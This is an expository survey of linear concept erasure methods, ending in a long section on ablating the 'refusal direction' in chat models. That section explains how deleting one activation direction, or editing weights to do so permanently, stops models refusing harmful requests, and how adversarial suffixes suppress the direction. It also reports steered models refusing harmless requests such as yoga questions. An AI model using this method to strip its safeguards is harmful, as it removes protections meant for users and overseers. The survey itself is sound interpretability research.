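The two methods give different results for where BERT uses the tags. Erasing them with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while erasing them with LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The LEACE result is easier to believe, because INLP deleted nearly half of BERT's dimensions. Linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers, so this is another case where the layer at which a property is easiest to read is not the one where the model depends on it most.

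In the original figure, BERT predicted words slightly better with random directions deleted than with no edit. This was a mistake, because one of the researchers had mistyped BERT's unedited accuracy as 0.892 instead of 0.928.

### Concept scrubbing

After a concept is erased at one layer, later layers can rebuild it, as amnesic probing had found. Using INLP at every layer destroys so much information at each one that the model outputs gibberish. LEACE makes erasure at every layer practical, and Belrose and colleagues call this procedure concept scrubbing.

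The procedure runs a sample of labelled text up to the input of the first layer, then fits and applies a LEACE edit there. It passes the edited vectors through the layer, fits a second edit on the output, and continues this way to the last layer. The edits are fitted in order because each one changes the vectors that later layers receive. Edits fitted independently on the unmodified model would be computed from the wrong averages and could leave some of the concept behind.

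Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique projection can make a vector longer. In early runs on some models, the vectors grew from layer to layer until the computation failed. To prevent this, the researchers mixed the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one from SAL, in the proportion that keeps the total variance from rising. The mixture still guards the labels, because both matrices send $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero and so does any weighted average of them.

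They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4 million to test them. A separate program supplied the part-of-speech tags. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor based only on how often each token occurs.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
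|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The comparison between LEACE and SAL is convincing evidence for a narrower claim, that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on this information. Both methods delete the same directions, yet SAL does far more harm.

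It is less clear how much of the remaining loss is due to part of speech. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only grammatical information should still benefit somewhat from the preceding words, so part of the damage probably comes from giving the layers vectors unlike those in training. Removing random directions barely controls for this, because a random direction is unlikely to matter much to the model. Belrose and colleagues wanted tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech, with checks on whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

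Scrubbing also may not stop a layer from using the concept in its own calculation, because transformer layers are nonlinear. In the toy example, a layer that receives the edited vectors could recover gender by multiplying the first and third coordinates. If the layer then wrote the result into the residual stream, the next edit would delete it, but the layer would already have used it.

### Several linear outputs used together

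A guarded concept can be recovered even without nonlinear layers. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied whether someone can infer the concept from the predictions of a linear classifier trained on the erased vectors for another task. They measured guardedness by cross-entropy and called the condition log-linear guardedness.

If the first classifier chooses between only two labels, its predictions provably cannot reveal more about the concept than the vectors do. The proof assumes classifiers that round their probability to one of two fixed values, which makes the condition stricter than equal means. The toy words fail this condition because, with that rounding, the threshold that gets three words right beats a constant guess.

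With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. Suppose a classifier for the rescaled toy words has four outputs, with weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. A different output is highest for each word, so anyone who knows which output is highest knows the quadrant, which determines the gender. Each output is linear and has the same average for both genders, but picking the highest one is a nonlinear step.

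Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies, until a linear probe could predict gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the majority gender. The outputs of two-way profession classifiers then revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier with several outputs specifically to pass gender on, 4 to 8 outputs were enough to recover it almost perfectly.

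That classifier was constructed to reveal the erased concept, and an ordinary one may reveal much less. The result matters mostly because it disproves an assumption in the INLP papers that a language model's final layer, being linear, could not recover an erased concept. Although linear, the layer has one output for every token in the vocabulary and compares them all.

The same paper also notes that approximate guardedness can hold even when a probe is always right. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 50.1% every time has almost the same cross-entropy as a coin flip. Exactly equal class means rule this out, but the means are never exactly equal on new data, so a probe's loss and accuracy are both worth reporting.

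### Keeping information about the task

A concept often correlates with something worth keeping, and the difference in means then includes both. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second requirement to LEACE. If $Y$ is the label for the task, their method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest edit with

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$$

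so that the vectors lose all covariance with the concept and keep all covariance with the task. This works as long as the two sets of directions don't overlap. It deletes the same directions as LEACE and differs only in where the edited vectors end up.

They also proved that if someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularization (a penalty on large weights), every edit that deletes the same directions leads to identical predictions. An invertible linear map connects any two such sets of edited vectors, and the classifier's weights can compensate for it. For such a classifier, neither their own method nor LEACE's smallest possible edit is better than a plain mean projection. The choice of edit matters if the classifier has a penalty on its weights, or if it stays fixed, which is the usual situation with a language model.

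Holstege and colleagues tried the fixed case on the last layer of three Llama models. Each prompt named a profession, and the model continued with "he" or "she". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual gender score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score goes up by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

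| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All the edits removed the influence of stereotype and pushed it slightly past zero. SPLINCE left factual gender with more influence than LEACE did in every model, but in the two Llama 2 models that influence rose by more than half instead of staying the same. Preserving a covariance evidently doesn't ensure that the model uses it as before. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where its second requirement can force a large distortion.

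*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* trains a transformation that separates the concept from the task, then applies existing erasure methods. Accuracy on the combination of task and concept labels where the classifier does worst rose by 21.89 points on average, and about as much of the concept was still recoverable as before.

### Leakage within groups

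He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the concept and the task are associated, vectors that guard the concept over the whole population and still support a linear prediction of the task must reveal the concept within at least one task group.

Their main example is a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Among images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, against 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages $g_1$ on images with the condition and $g_0$ on those without, and the tube makes no further difference. The average score is then $g_0+0.88\,(g_1-g_0)$ for images with a tube and $g_0+0.11\,(g_1-g_0)$ for images without one, a difference of $0.77\,(g_1-g_0)$. Linear guardedness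 requires this difference to be zero, so $g_1=g_0$ and the score has the same average with and without pneumothorax. A guarded linear score that does detect pneumothorax must therefore differ, on average, between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

The experiment used vectors from an image model trained on chest X-rays. He and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax detector from 0.907 to 0.731. A probe for the tube among patients with the same diagnosis still reached 0.771, down from 0.870. That score came from the better of a linear probe and a small neural network, and the linear probe alone reached 0.606.

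Less careful checks would have missed this. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data LEACE had used. A probe that ignored the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the vectors seemed to add nothing.

The researchers' alternative, TC-LEACE, applies the LEACE formula to the tube label within each diagnosis group and allows the tube and the diagnosis to stay associated overall. The linear detector of pneumothorax recovered to 0.865, and the probe within groups stayed at 0.767. TC-LEACE therefore improves usefulness but hardly changes what a determined attacker can find out. On 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. Its advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

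Professions and gender are associated in the same way, which may explain why the gender gap came back when Belrose and colleagues refitted their profession classifier. This association is also a reason to prefer the design of the INLP biography experiment, where each gender classifier saw people from only one profession. SPLINCE has the same conflict because it deliberately keeps the linear signal about the task, so it must leave the concept readable within groups whenever the task and the concept are associated.

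### Nonlinear erasers

The CelebA experiments also measured how much a nonlinear probe can recover after LEACE. On photographs not used to fit the edit, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 across the four image models, so the guarantee held only approximately. Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

Several methods also try to block nonlinear probes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a projection that makes the classes' entire distributions match, whereas LEACE matches only their averages. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer makes the concept harder to recover. On GloVe vectors and other data, some settings brought probes close to random guessing. The method had trouble with strong linear signals unless it was applied in stages or kept few dimensions.

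Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually remove the vectors' dependence on the concept and measure how much task performance drops at each step. Performance dropped less for vectors from more capable models, which seem to separate the concept from the task more clearly before erasure.

Defeating a particular set of probes does not prove that all probes will fail, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) criticizes earlier nonlinear methods, including distribution matching, for offering only limited guarantees. Its method trains an encoder to produce a representation independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from that representation and the concept's value. Independence and accurate reconstruction together give a guarantee against nonlinear probes. The decoder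 can also rebuild a vector with a different value of the concept.

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no edit can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to break the encryption to find it. Real embeddings are presumably far from this case, but it explains why a guarantee against all probes is much harder to get than one against linear probes.

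Even perfect erasure would not guarantee that the concept stays hidden. He and colleagues proved that if the concept and the task are associated, vectors that are independent of the concept but still informative about the task must reveal something about the concept to anyone who knows the task label. This can happen even without an association. Suppose the task and the concept are two independent coin flips, and the edited vector records only whether they match. The vector alone contains no information about the concept, but someone who also knows the task label can work out the concept exactly.

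## Ablating the refusal direction in chat models (2024)

Researchers who erased gender from vectors mostly tested whether a probe could still read it, while Arditi and colleagues studied the model's behaviour. Developers fine-tune chat models, training them further on selected examples, to follow harmless instructions and refuse harmful ones. Nobody had a good account of what happens inside a model when it refuses. Arditi and colleagues proposed that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. If so, deleting the component along that direction should stop a model from refusing, and adding to it should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer.

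"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests ablation on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion learned parameters, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The developers did not all train refusal in the same way, so a result that holds for all 13 is unlikely to come from one company's training method.

### Two lists of instructions

The direction comes from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones, drawn from public collections, include a request for help with cheating in online exams. The harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as describing two benefits of going to college. The researchers ran each instruction through the model and recorded the activations just before the answer begins, when the model has read the whole request but written nothing. They then subtracted one average from the other:

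$$\delta=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad r=\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}$$

Every layer has its own activations, so each model yields many such differences. The researchers chose one per model based on its effect on the model's behaviour, not on how well it separated the two lists.

The lists are not matched pairs like "she" and "he", which differ mainly in gender. A request about cheating and a question about college differ in topic and wording, and the difference in means includes those features too. The calculation alone therefore can't show that $r$ has anything to do with refusal. The evidence for that depends on what happens when the direction is removed.

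### Deleting and adding the direction

Directional ablation is the projection used throughout the earlier work:

$$x'=x-r\,(r\cdot x)$$

Arditi and colleagues applied the projection to every token in every layer. For the converse test, they added the whole difference, $x'=x+\delta$, to every token at the one layer it came from. At the token position where they measured $\delta$, this moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one.

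Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that shares no instructions with the two lists. Ablation sharply reduced refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, classified 97% of Llama 3 8B's answers as safe before ablation and 15% after.

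At least 14 of the 100 answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still scored as safe. Some were probably like an example the researchers print from Llama 3 70B. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the ablated model offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Conversely, Qwen 72B began one answer with a refusal but then gave the harmful content. Neither score alone would reliably show whether ablation had removed refusal.

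The ablated Llama 3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence word for word when asked, so ablation does more than block a few phrases. Researchers can also make the ablation permanent by editing the model's weights, which has an identical effect on its activations.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous, and refused to list present continuous verbs on the grounds that doing so would be illegal and unethical.

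A third experiment changed the prompt instead of the activations. Appending certain strings of apparent nonsense to a harmful request makes a model comply. Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 1.8B 128 harmful requests in three versions: alone, with one such string, and with a random string of the same length. The activations stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when the string was random, but resembled those for harmless requests when it was the effective one. The researchers traced part of the change to eight attention heads, separate units within the attention step, that normally write strongly to the refusal direction. These heads usually draw on the harmful instruction, but when the effective string was present they drew on it instead. This evidence is useful because the direction predicted behaviour in an unedited model, though it comes from one small model and one string.

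### Where the direction was not enough

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but the Llama 2 results make "necessary" look too strong. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), the ablated Llama 2 7B gave answers that counted as successful harmful responses to 79.9% of 159 instructions from HarmBench. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which asks for safe and ethical answers, the rate was 22.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, adding the default prompt lowered the rate from 62.9% to 4.4%.

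The prompt's text alone doesn't explain this, since the same system prompt hardly changed the results for ablated Qwen models (79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model). The researchers suggest that Llama 2 responds more strongly to system-level instructions in general. Some of the unsuccessful answers may have been unhelpful rather than explicit refusals, but a model that can still avoid harmful answers when told to has some way of doing so without $r$.

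*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) replicated the ablation, also with mixed results. Refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model, but to zero in two other model families. The replication edited a single layer, so other layers could still write to the direction.

### Effects on other abilities

The researchers compared each model with its ablated version on several standard tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest model in each family.

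| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, ablated | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 47.1 | 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 | 73.5 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 | 63.1 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

MMLU scores fell by an average of only about half a point across all 13 models. Qwen 7B did worst, losing 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on a set of school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the five shown here and by up to 5.9 points across all 13.

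Arditi and colleagues point out that some TruthfulQA categories, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. The ablated version answered that there was no definitive proof but then suggested reasons for a cover-up. Rejecting a false premise is not quite refusal, but it seems to depend partly on the same direction.

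Ablating the refusal direction does much less damage than scrubbing part of speech, probably because a language model needs grammar to predict almost every word, while most test questions don't call for a refusal.

### Refusal, harm or danger?

Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" but say its meaning remains unclear. It could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Their experiments give some support to the harm reading. When they added the direction, Gemma's refusals described yoga and verbs as dangerous or unethical, as one would expect if the model had started to treat those requests as harmful. A direction that merely triggered refusal need not have produced such reasons. Still, chat models often give safety reasons when they refuse, so the wording isn't conclusive.

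The same direction also appears in base models, which have not been fine-tuned. These models only continue text and do not refuse harmful requests. In the four the researchers examined, activations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful instructions and much less on harmless ones. Fine-tuning seems to have connected refusal to something the model already represented, so "harm" or "danger" describes the direction's original role more naturally than "refusal" does.

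Later work separates harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction itself. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, but the two had opposite effects in a prompt designed to distinguish them. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added a harmful-minus-normal direction to Gemma-2-9B as it responded to questions about itself that it already refused. The refusals remained, but the rate of words about content safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate stayed between 1.13 and 2.16. The direction could change the apparent reason for a refusal without changing the decision. Refusal may also involve more than one direction, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language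 Models* (2026) found several that differ geometrically but share a large common component.

### Comparison with neutralize

Neutralize, the first step of Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing, uses the same subtraction. Almost everything around the subtraction is different.

| | Neutralize (2016) | Directional ablation (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $w-(w\cdot g)\,g$, divided by its length | $x-(x\cdot r)\,r$ |
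| Vectors edited | Gender-neutral words in a fixed table, once | Every token's vector in every layer, each time the model runs |
| Source of the direction | Top principal component of the differences within ten word pairs | Difference between the average activations for two lists of instructions |
| Length afterwards | Restored to 1 | Left as the subtraction leaves it |
| Success | Neutral words equally close to "he" and "she", and fewer stereotyped analogies | Fewer refusals of harmful requests, with other abilities intact |

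Directional ablation has no list of exceptions and applies to harmless and harmful questions alike. If the model also uses the direction for something worth keeping, such as rejecting a conspiracy theory, ablation impairs that too. The lower TruthfulQA scores may reflect this kind of damage, similar to removing gender from the embedding of "queen".

The difference in means and the principal component of the pair differences agree when there is only one pair of examples. With several matched pairs, the difference in means is the average of the pair differences, so opposite differences cancel. They reinforce each other in the principal component, which depends on squared lengths. Finding the principal component also requires matched pairs, while Arditi and colleagues' difference in means can be computed from any two groups.

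Restoring the length matters in an embedding because many programs compare word vectors by their dot product, and a shortened vector would seem less similar to everything. If a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along the direction, projection leaves a vector of length 0.8, and rescaling multiplies every remaining component by 1.25, including any indirect traces of gender. Directional ablation doesn't rescale, so those traces keep their original size. The difference probably matters less in a transformer, whose layers usually rescale their inputs.

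Ablating the refusal direction differs from hard debiasing most in how its success was tested. Hard debiasing lowered the score for stereotyped analogies almost by construction, but setting the component along $r$ to zero does not mathematically guarantee any change in a model's answers. The model could have kept refusing by other means, and in most cases it did not. The drop in refusals is therefore much better evidence for a claim about behaviour than the analogy test was for a claim about bias.

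The drop in refusals is weak evidence about what the model still represents. Arditi and colleagues asked the ablated Llama 3 8B which of five requests it would accept. Like the original model, it said it would accept requests for a detective story and a list of tourist attractions and reject the other three, including one for a violent manifesto. Its reasons had become incoherent, though. It said it would reject one dangerous request because the request was a factual question, not a creative one. This is a single example, but the ablated model could evidently still sort the requests, even though it no longer reliably refused them.

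### Why the difference in means?

Arditi and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for using the difference in means. Nora Belrose's *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal* (2023), a blog post from the research group EleutherAI, starts from the possibility that a researcher's labels don't quite match the concept the model uses. For example, a researcher might label instructions as harmful or harmless while the model acts on whether it ought to refuse.

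Suppose the model reads its own concept from a vector $x$ with a linear score, $\eta(x)=\beta\cdot x+\alpha$, where $\beta$ is unknown. Then $\beta\cdot\delta$ must be positive as long as the score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess, for a convex loss that never rises when the score moves towards the correct label.

The proof is by contradiction. If $\beta\cdot\delta$ were zero or negative, the average score for positive examples would be no higher than the average for negative ones. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because each one moves towards its correct label or stays the same. A constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the score, which contradicts the assumption that the score does better than any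 constant guess.

Adding a unit vector $u$ to an activation changes the model's score by $\beta\cdot u$. If $u$ points along $\delta$, the change is always positive under the assumption that $\beta\cdot\delta>0$. For any other direction, some possible $\beta$ makes the change negative, because the assumption doesn't constrain the part of $\beta$ perpendicular to $\delta$. For example, if $\delta$ points along $(1,0)$, $u=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $\beta=(1,-2)$, then $\beta\cdot\delta$ is positive but $\beta\cdot u=0.8-1.2=-0.4$, so the edit pushes the model's concept the wrong way.

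Worst-case optimality in this sense guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, and it assumes that the model reads the concept linearly. The result helps explain why adding the refusal direction works even if the labels poorly match what the model represents. But because the guarantee covers any concept that predicts the labels, it doesn't establish whether the direction represents refusal or harm.

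The theorem covers addition but not projection. A follow-up post by EleutherAI extends the result to erasure when the label of every vector is known. With two equally common classes, the smallest edit that removes all linear information subtracts $\tfrac12\delta$ from every positive example and adds $\tfrac12\delta$ to every negative one. Because this edit depends on the label, it can leave information about the label that a nonlinear probe can detect. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained on the edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Directional ablation does not use the label, so it cannot add information in this way.

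### When ablation is the smallest edit

The LEACE formula gives the smallest edit that makes two class averages equal, and it differs from ablation in general. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that the two coincide when the vectors average zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. The two-class LEACE formula shows why. With the average $\mu$ equal to zero and the covariance matrix equal to the identity, it becomes

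$$x-\frac{\delta\cdot x}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta=x-r\,(r\cdot x)$$

which is directional ablation. The abstract calls the standard steering method a special case of LEACE, and this is correct, but activations in a real model rarely meet these conditions, so ablation usually changes them more than LEACE would.

Ablation still makes the class averages equal, and so achieves linear guardedness, if $r$ is the difference in means of the same vectors it edits. But Arditi and colleagues took $r$ from one layer and removed it from all of them. At another layer, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations may point in a different direction, and a linear probe could still use whatever part of it is not along $r$. Even at the original layer, removing $r$ earlier in the model changes the activations that arrive there. Concept scrubbing refits the edit at each layer. Directional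 ablation uses the same formula as concept erasure, but with a single direction at every layer, so it is not guaranteed to erase the concept.

### Zero as a baseline

Projection sets the component along $r$ to zero, which makes sense only if zero means the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that there's no reason to assume this. Activations often lie far from the origin, and a model normally has some baseline level of a behaviour.

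Suppose that harmless prompts have an average component of 5 along $r$ and harmful prompts an average of 8. Moving a typical harmful prompt to the harmless level requires a shift of 3. Ablation shifts it by 8 and also shifts a typical harmless prompt by 5, so both end up at a value the model may never have encountered. Marshall and colleagues put the harmless average back in after the projection:

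$$x'=x-r\,(r\cdot x)+r\,(r\cdot\mu_{\text{harmless}})+\alpha\,\delta$$

With $\alpha=0$, every vector gets the average harmless component, 5 in the example, and with $\alpha=1$, it gets the average harmful one, 8. The edit is affine, meaning that it combines a linear map with a constant. Ablation is the case where the harmless average is zero and nothing is added back. LEACE also has a constant term, but it preserves the overall average, so with equally many prompts of each kind, it would leave both groups averaging 6.5.

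All three edits make the two averages equal, so a linear probe retrained on that layer could not beat a constant guess. But the rest of the model is not retrained, and it may respond very differently to values of 0, 5 and 6.5.

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten open models and used Llama 3 70B to judge whether each answer was a refusal. One of the ten was an RWKV model, a recurrent network that processes text by updating a running state. Ablation made it produce strings of digits and word fragments, but it could still write coherent text after the affine edit. From the activations, they concluded that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in this model. They did not see the same problem in Llama 2.

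This may explain why plain ablation worked in the 13 transformers Arditi and colleagues tested. They found that harmless activations have little alignment with the refusal direction, so zero is probably close to the harmless average in those models. They also favoured directions whose removal left behaviour on harmless prompts mostly unchanged. Success in these models is therefore weak evidence that zero is a good baseline in others.

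The affine edit also gave more consistent control than adding $\delta$ alone. On Llama 3 8B, adding $\delta$ made the model refuse a harmless request, but leaving it out did not stop the model from refusing a harmful one. With the affine edit, $\alpha$ determined whether the model refused in both cases. Control was still imperfect. In preliminary tests, LEACE did not improve it and often made it worse. Marshall and colleagues suggest that either the estimated direction is flawed or projection does not fully erase the information.

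## What remains after a refusal direction is ablated

Gonen and Goldberg could still recover most words' gender leaning after debiasing had set the gender component to zero. A similar test for a chat model is whether a probe can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the model's refusal direction is ablated. Arditi and colleagues studied the model's answers instead, so most of the evidence comes from later work.

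### What the equal-means condition predicts

The equal-means theorem implies that ablation makes linear probes fail on the vectors used to compute the refusal direction $r$. Any conclusion about the other layers is an inference from the theorem, and only experiments can show how much it matters in practice.

Take a template token just before the answer, which is the same in every prompt. In the unedited model, let $\delta^{(l)}$ be the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one at layer $l$. Projecting $r$ out at that layer leaves

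$$\delta^{(l)}-r\,(r\cdot\delta^{(l)}),\qquad\text{a vector of length}\ \ \|\delta^{(l)}\|\sin\theta_l$$

where $\theta_l$ is the angle between $r$ and $\delta^{(l)}$. The remainder is zero only if the layer's own difference points along $r$. If $r=(1,0)$ and another layer's difference is $(3,4)$, projection leaves $(0,4)$, which is 80% of the original length.

This calculation ignores the effect of ablation at earlier layers. With ablation everywhere, each attention or MLP step receives edited vectors, so its output changes too. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between what step $k$ adds on average for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, in the ablated model. The template token has the same embedding in every prompt, so the difference between the two averages starts at zero, and after $K$ steps it is

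$$D_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\Delta_k-r\,(r\cdot\Delta_k)\big)$$

Ablation makes every term perpendicular to $r$, but the terms may not cancel, even at the layer that supplied $r$. In the unedited model, the parts of the terms perpendicular to $r$ do cancel at that layer, because the whole difference there lies along $r$.

Suppose two steps lead up to the layer where $r$ is measured, and they contribute $(2,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ to the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The total is $(5,0)$, which normalizes to $r=(1,0)$. Under ablation, the second step no longer receives the first coordinate, and it might contribute $(1,-0.4)$ instead. After projection, the two contributions are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-0.4)$. The averages now differ by 0.6 along the second coordinate, and a linear probe can use that difference to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

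The probe's accuracy depends on the spread of the activations, which the theorem does not take into account. If the second coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each class, a boundary halfway between the class averages sorts about 98% of prompts correctly. With a standard deviation of 2.4, it sorts about 55% correctly.

A direct test would be to run the ablated model on both kinds of prompt, train a new probe at every layer, and score each probe on prompts from a different source. Repeating this with a random direction ablated could serve as a control. The closest experiments each cover part of this test.

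### Probing for harm after a projection

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for subcategories of harmful questions, projected each probe's weight vector out of the activations, and trained new probes on the projected activations. The new probes also reached high accuracy across layers and subcategories in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B. The paper suggests that the subcategories may therefore be represented nonlinearly, but several linear directions would explain the result equally well.

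The procedure is essentially one round of INLP followed by another probe, and one round was rarely enough with word embeddings either. The result is weaker evidence about refusal ablation because the deleted directions came from probes, whereas removing a difference in means equalizes the two class averages in one step. The experiment also edited activations one layer at a time, so it shows what a probe can read at each layer but not how the model would behave.

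*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* probed OLMo-3 7B, an open model, after ablation had lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero. A probe for moral content still scored 100%, and the model's own moral judgments barely changed (0.73 against 0.75).

This probe, however, separated moral from neutral text, not harmful from harmless requests. It also scored 100% at each of 25 training checkpoints, so the task may be too easy to show a partial loss. Only a tenth of the refusal direction's length lay inside the moral subspace, the set of directions that the paper uses to represent moral content, so deleting it was very unlikely to damage the probe. The experiment shows that ablation preserves moral content in this model, but it does not show what happens to harmfulness.

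Even a successful probe for harmful requests would need careful checking. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that such probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes clearly outperformed word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but their advantage was much smaller on an independent set of prompts.

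A question about how to kill the lights in a room is harmless but contains an alarming verb, and there is no reason to expect that ablating a refusal direction would remove that verb from the model's activations. A probe that relied on vocabulary could therefore score well after ablation without detecting harm. The sports and clothing words in Gonen and Goldberg's clusters raise the same problem. A good test would use harmful and harmless prompts with matching vocabulary.

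Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablated the differences in means from several layers together and found no further effect on refusals. Refusal therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the differences that remain at other layers, though a probe might still detect them.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers better evidence that a model can represent an instruction as harmful without refusing it. The paper compares activations at two tokens, the last one of the user's instruction and the last one of the template that follows it. At each token, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful instructions the model refused and, separately, for harmless instructions it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for instructions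 the model got wrong, either harmful ones it accepted or harmless ones it refused.

At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the average for harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it refused were closer to the average for harmless ones. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. This held in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the template tokens, so it may well contain more information about the model's decision than about the request.

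The paper tested this by appending a question that changed the meaning of "No". The model was to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed Qwen 2's answer to "No". Subtracting the refusal direction did not, so the model still classified the request as harmful.

The geometry suggests that ablation would have a similar effect to subtracting a fixed vector, although the two edits differ and the model's answer to a question is a different measure from a probe. In Llama 2, the refusal and harmfulness directions had an average cosine of only about 0.1. Projecting one out would leave about 99.5% of the other's length, since $\sqrt{1-0.1^2}\approx0.995$. Later layers could still lose some of the harmfulness signal if they compute it from components that ablation has changed.

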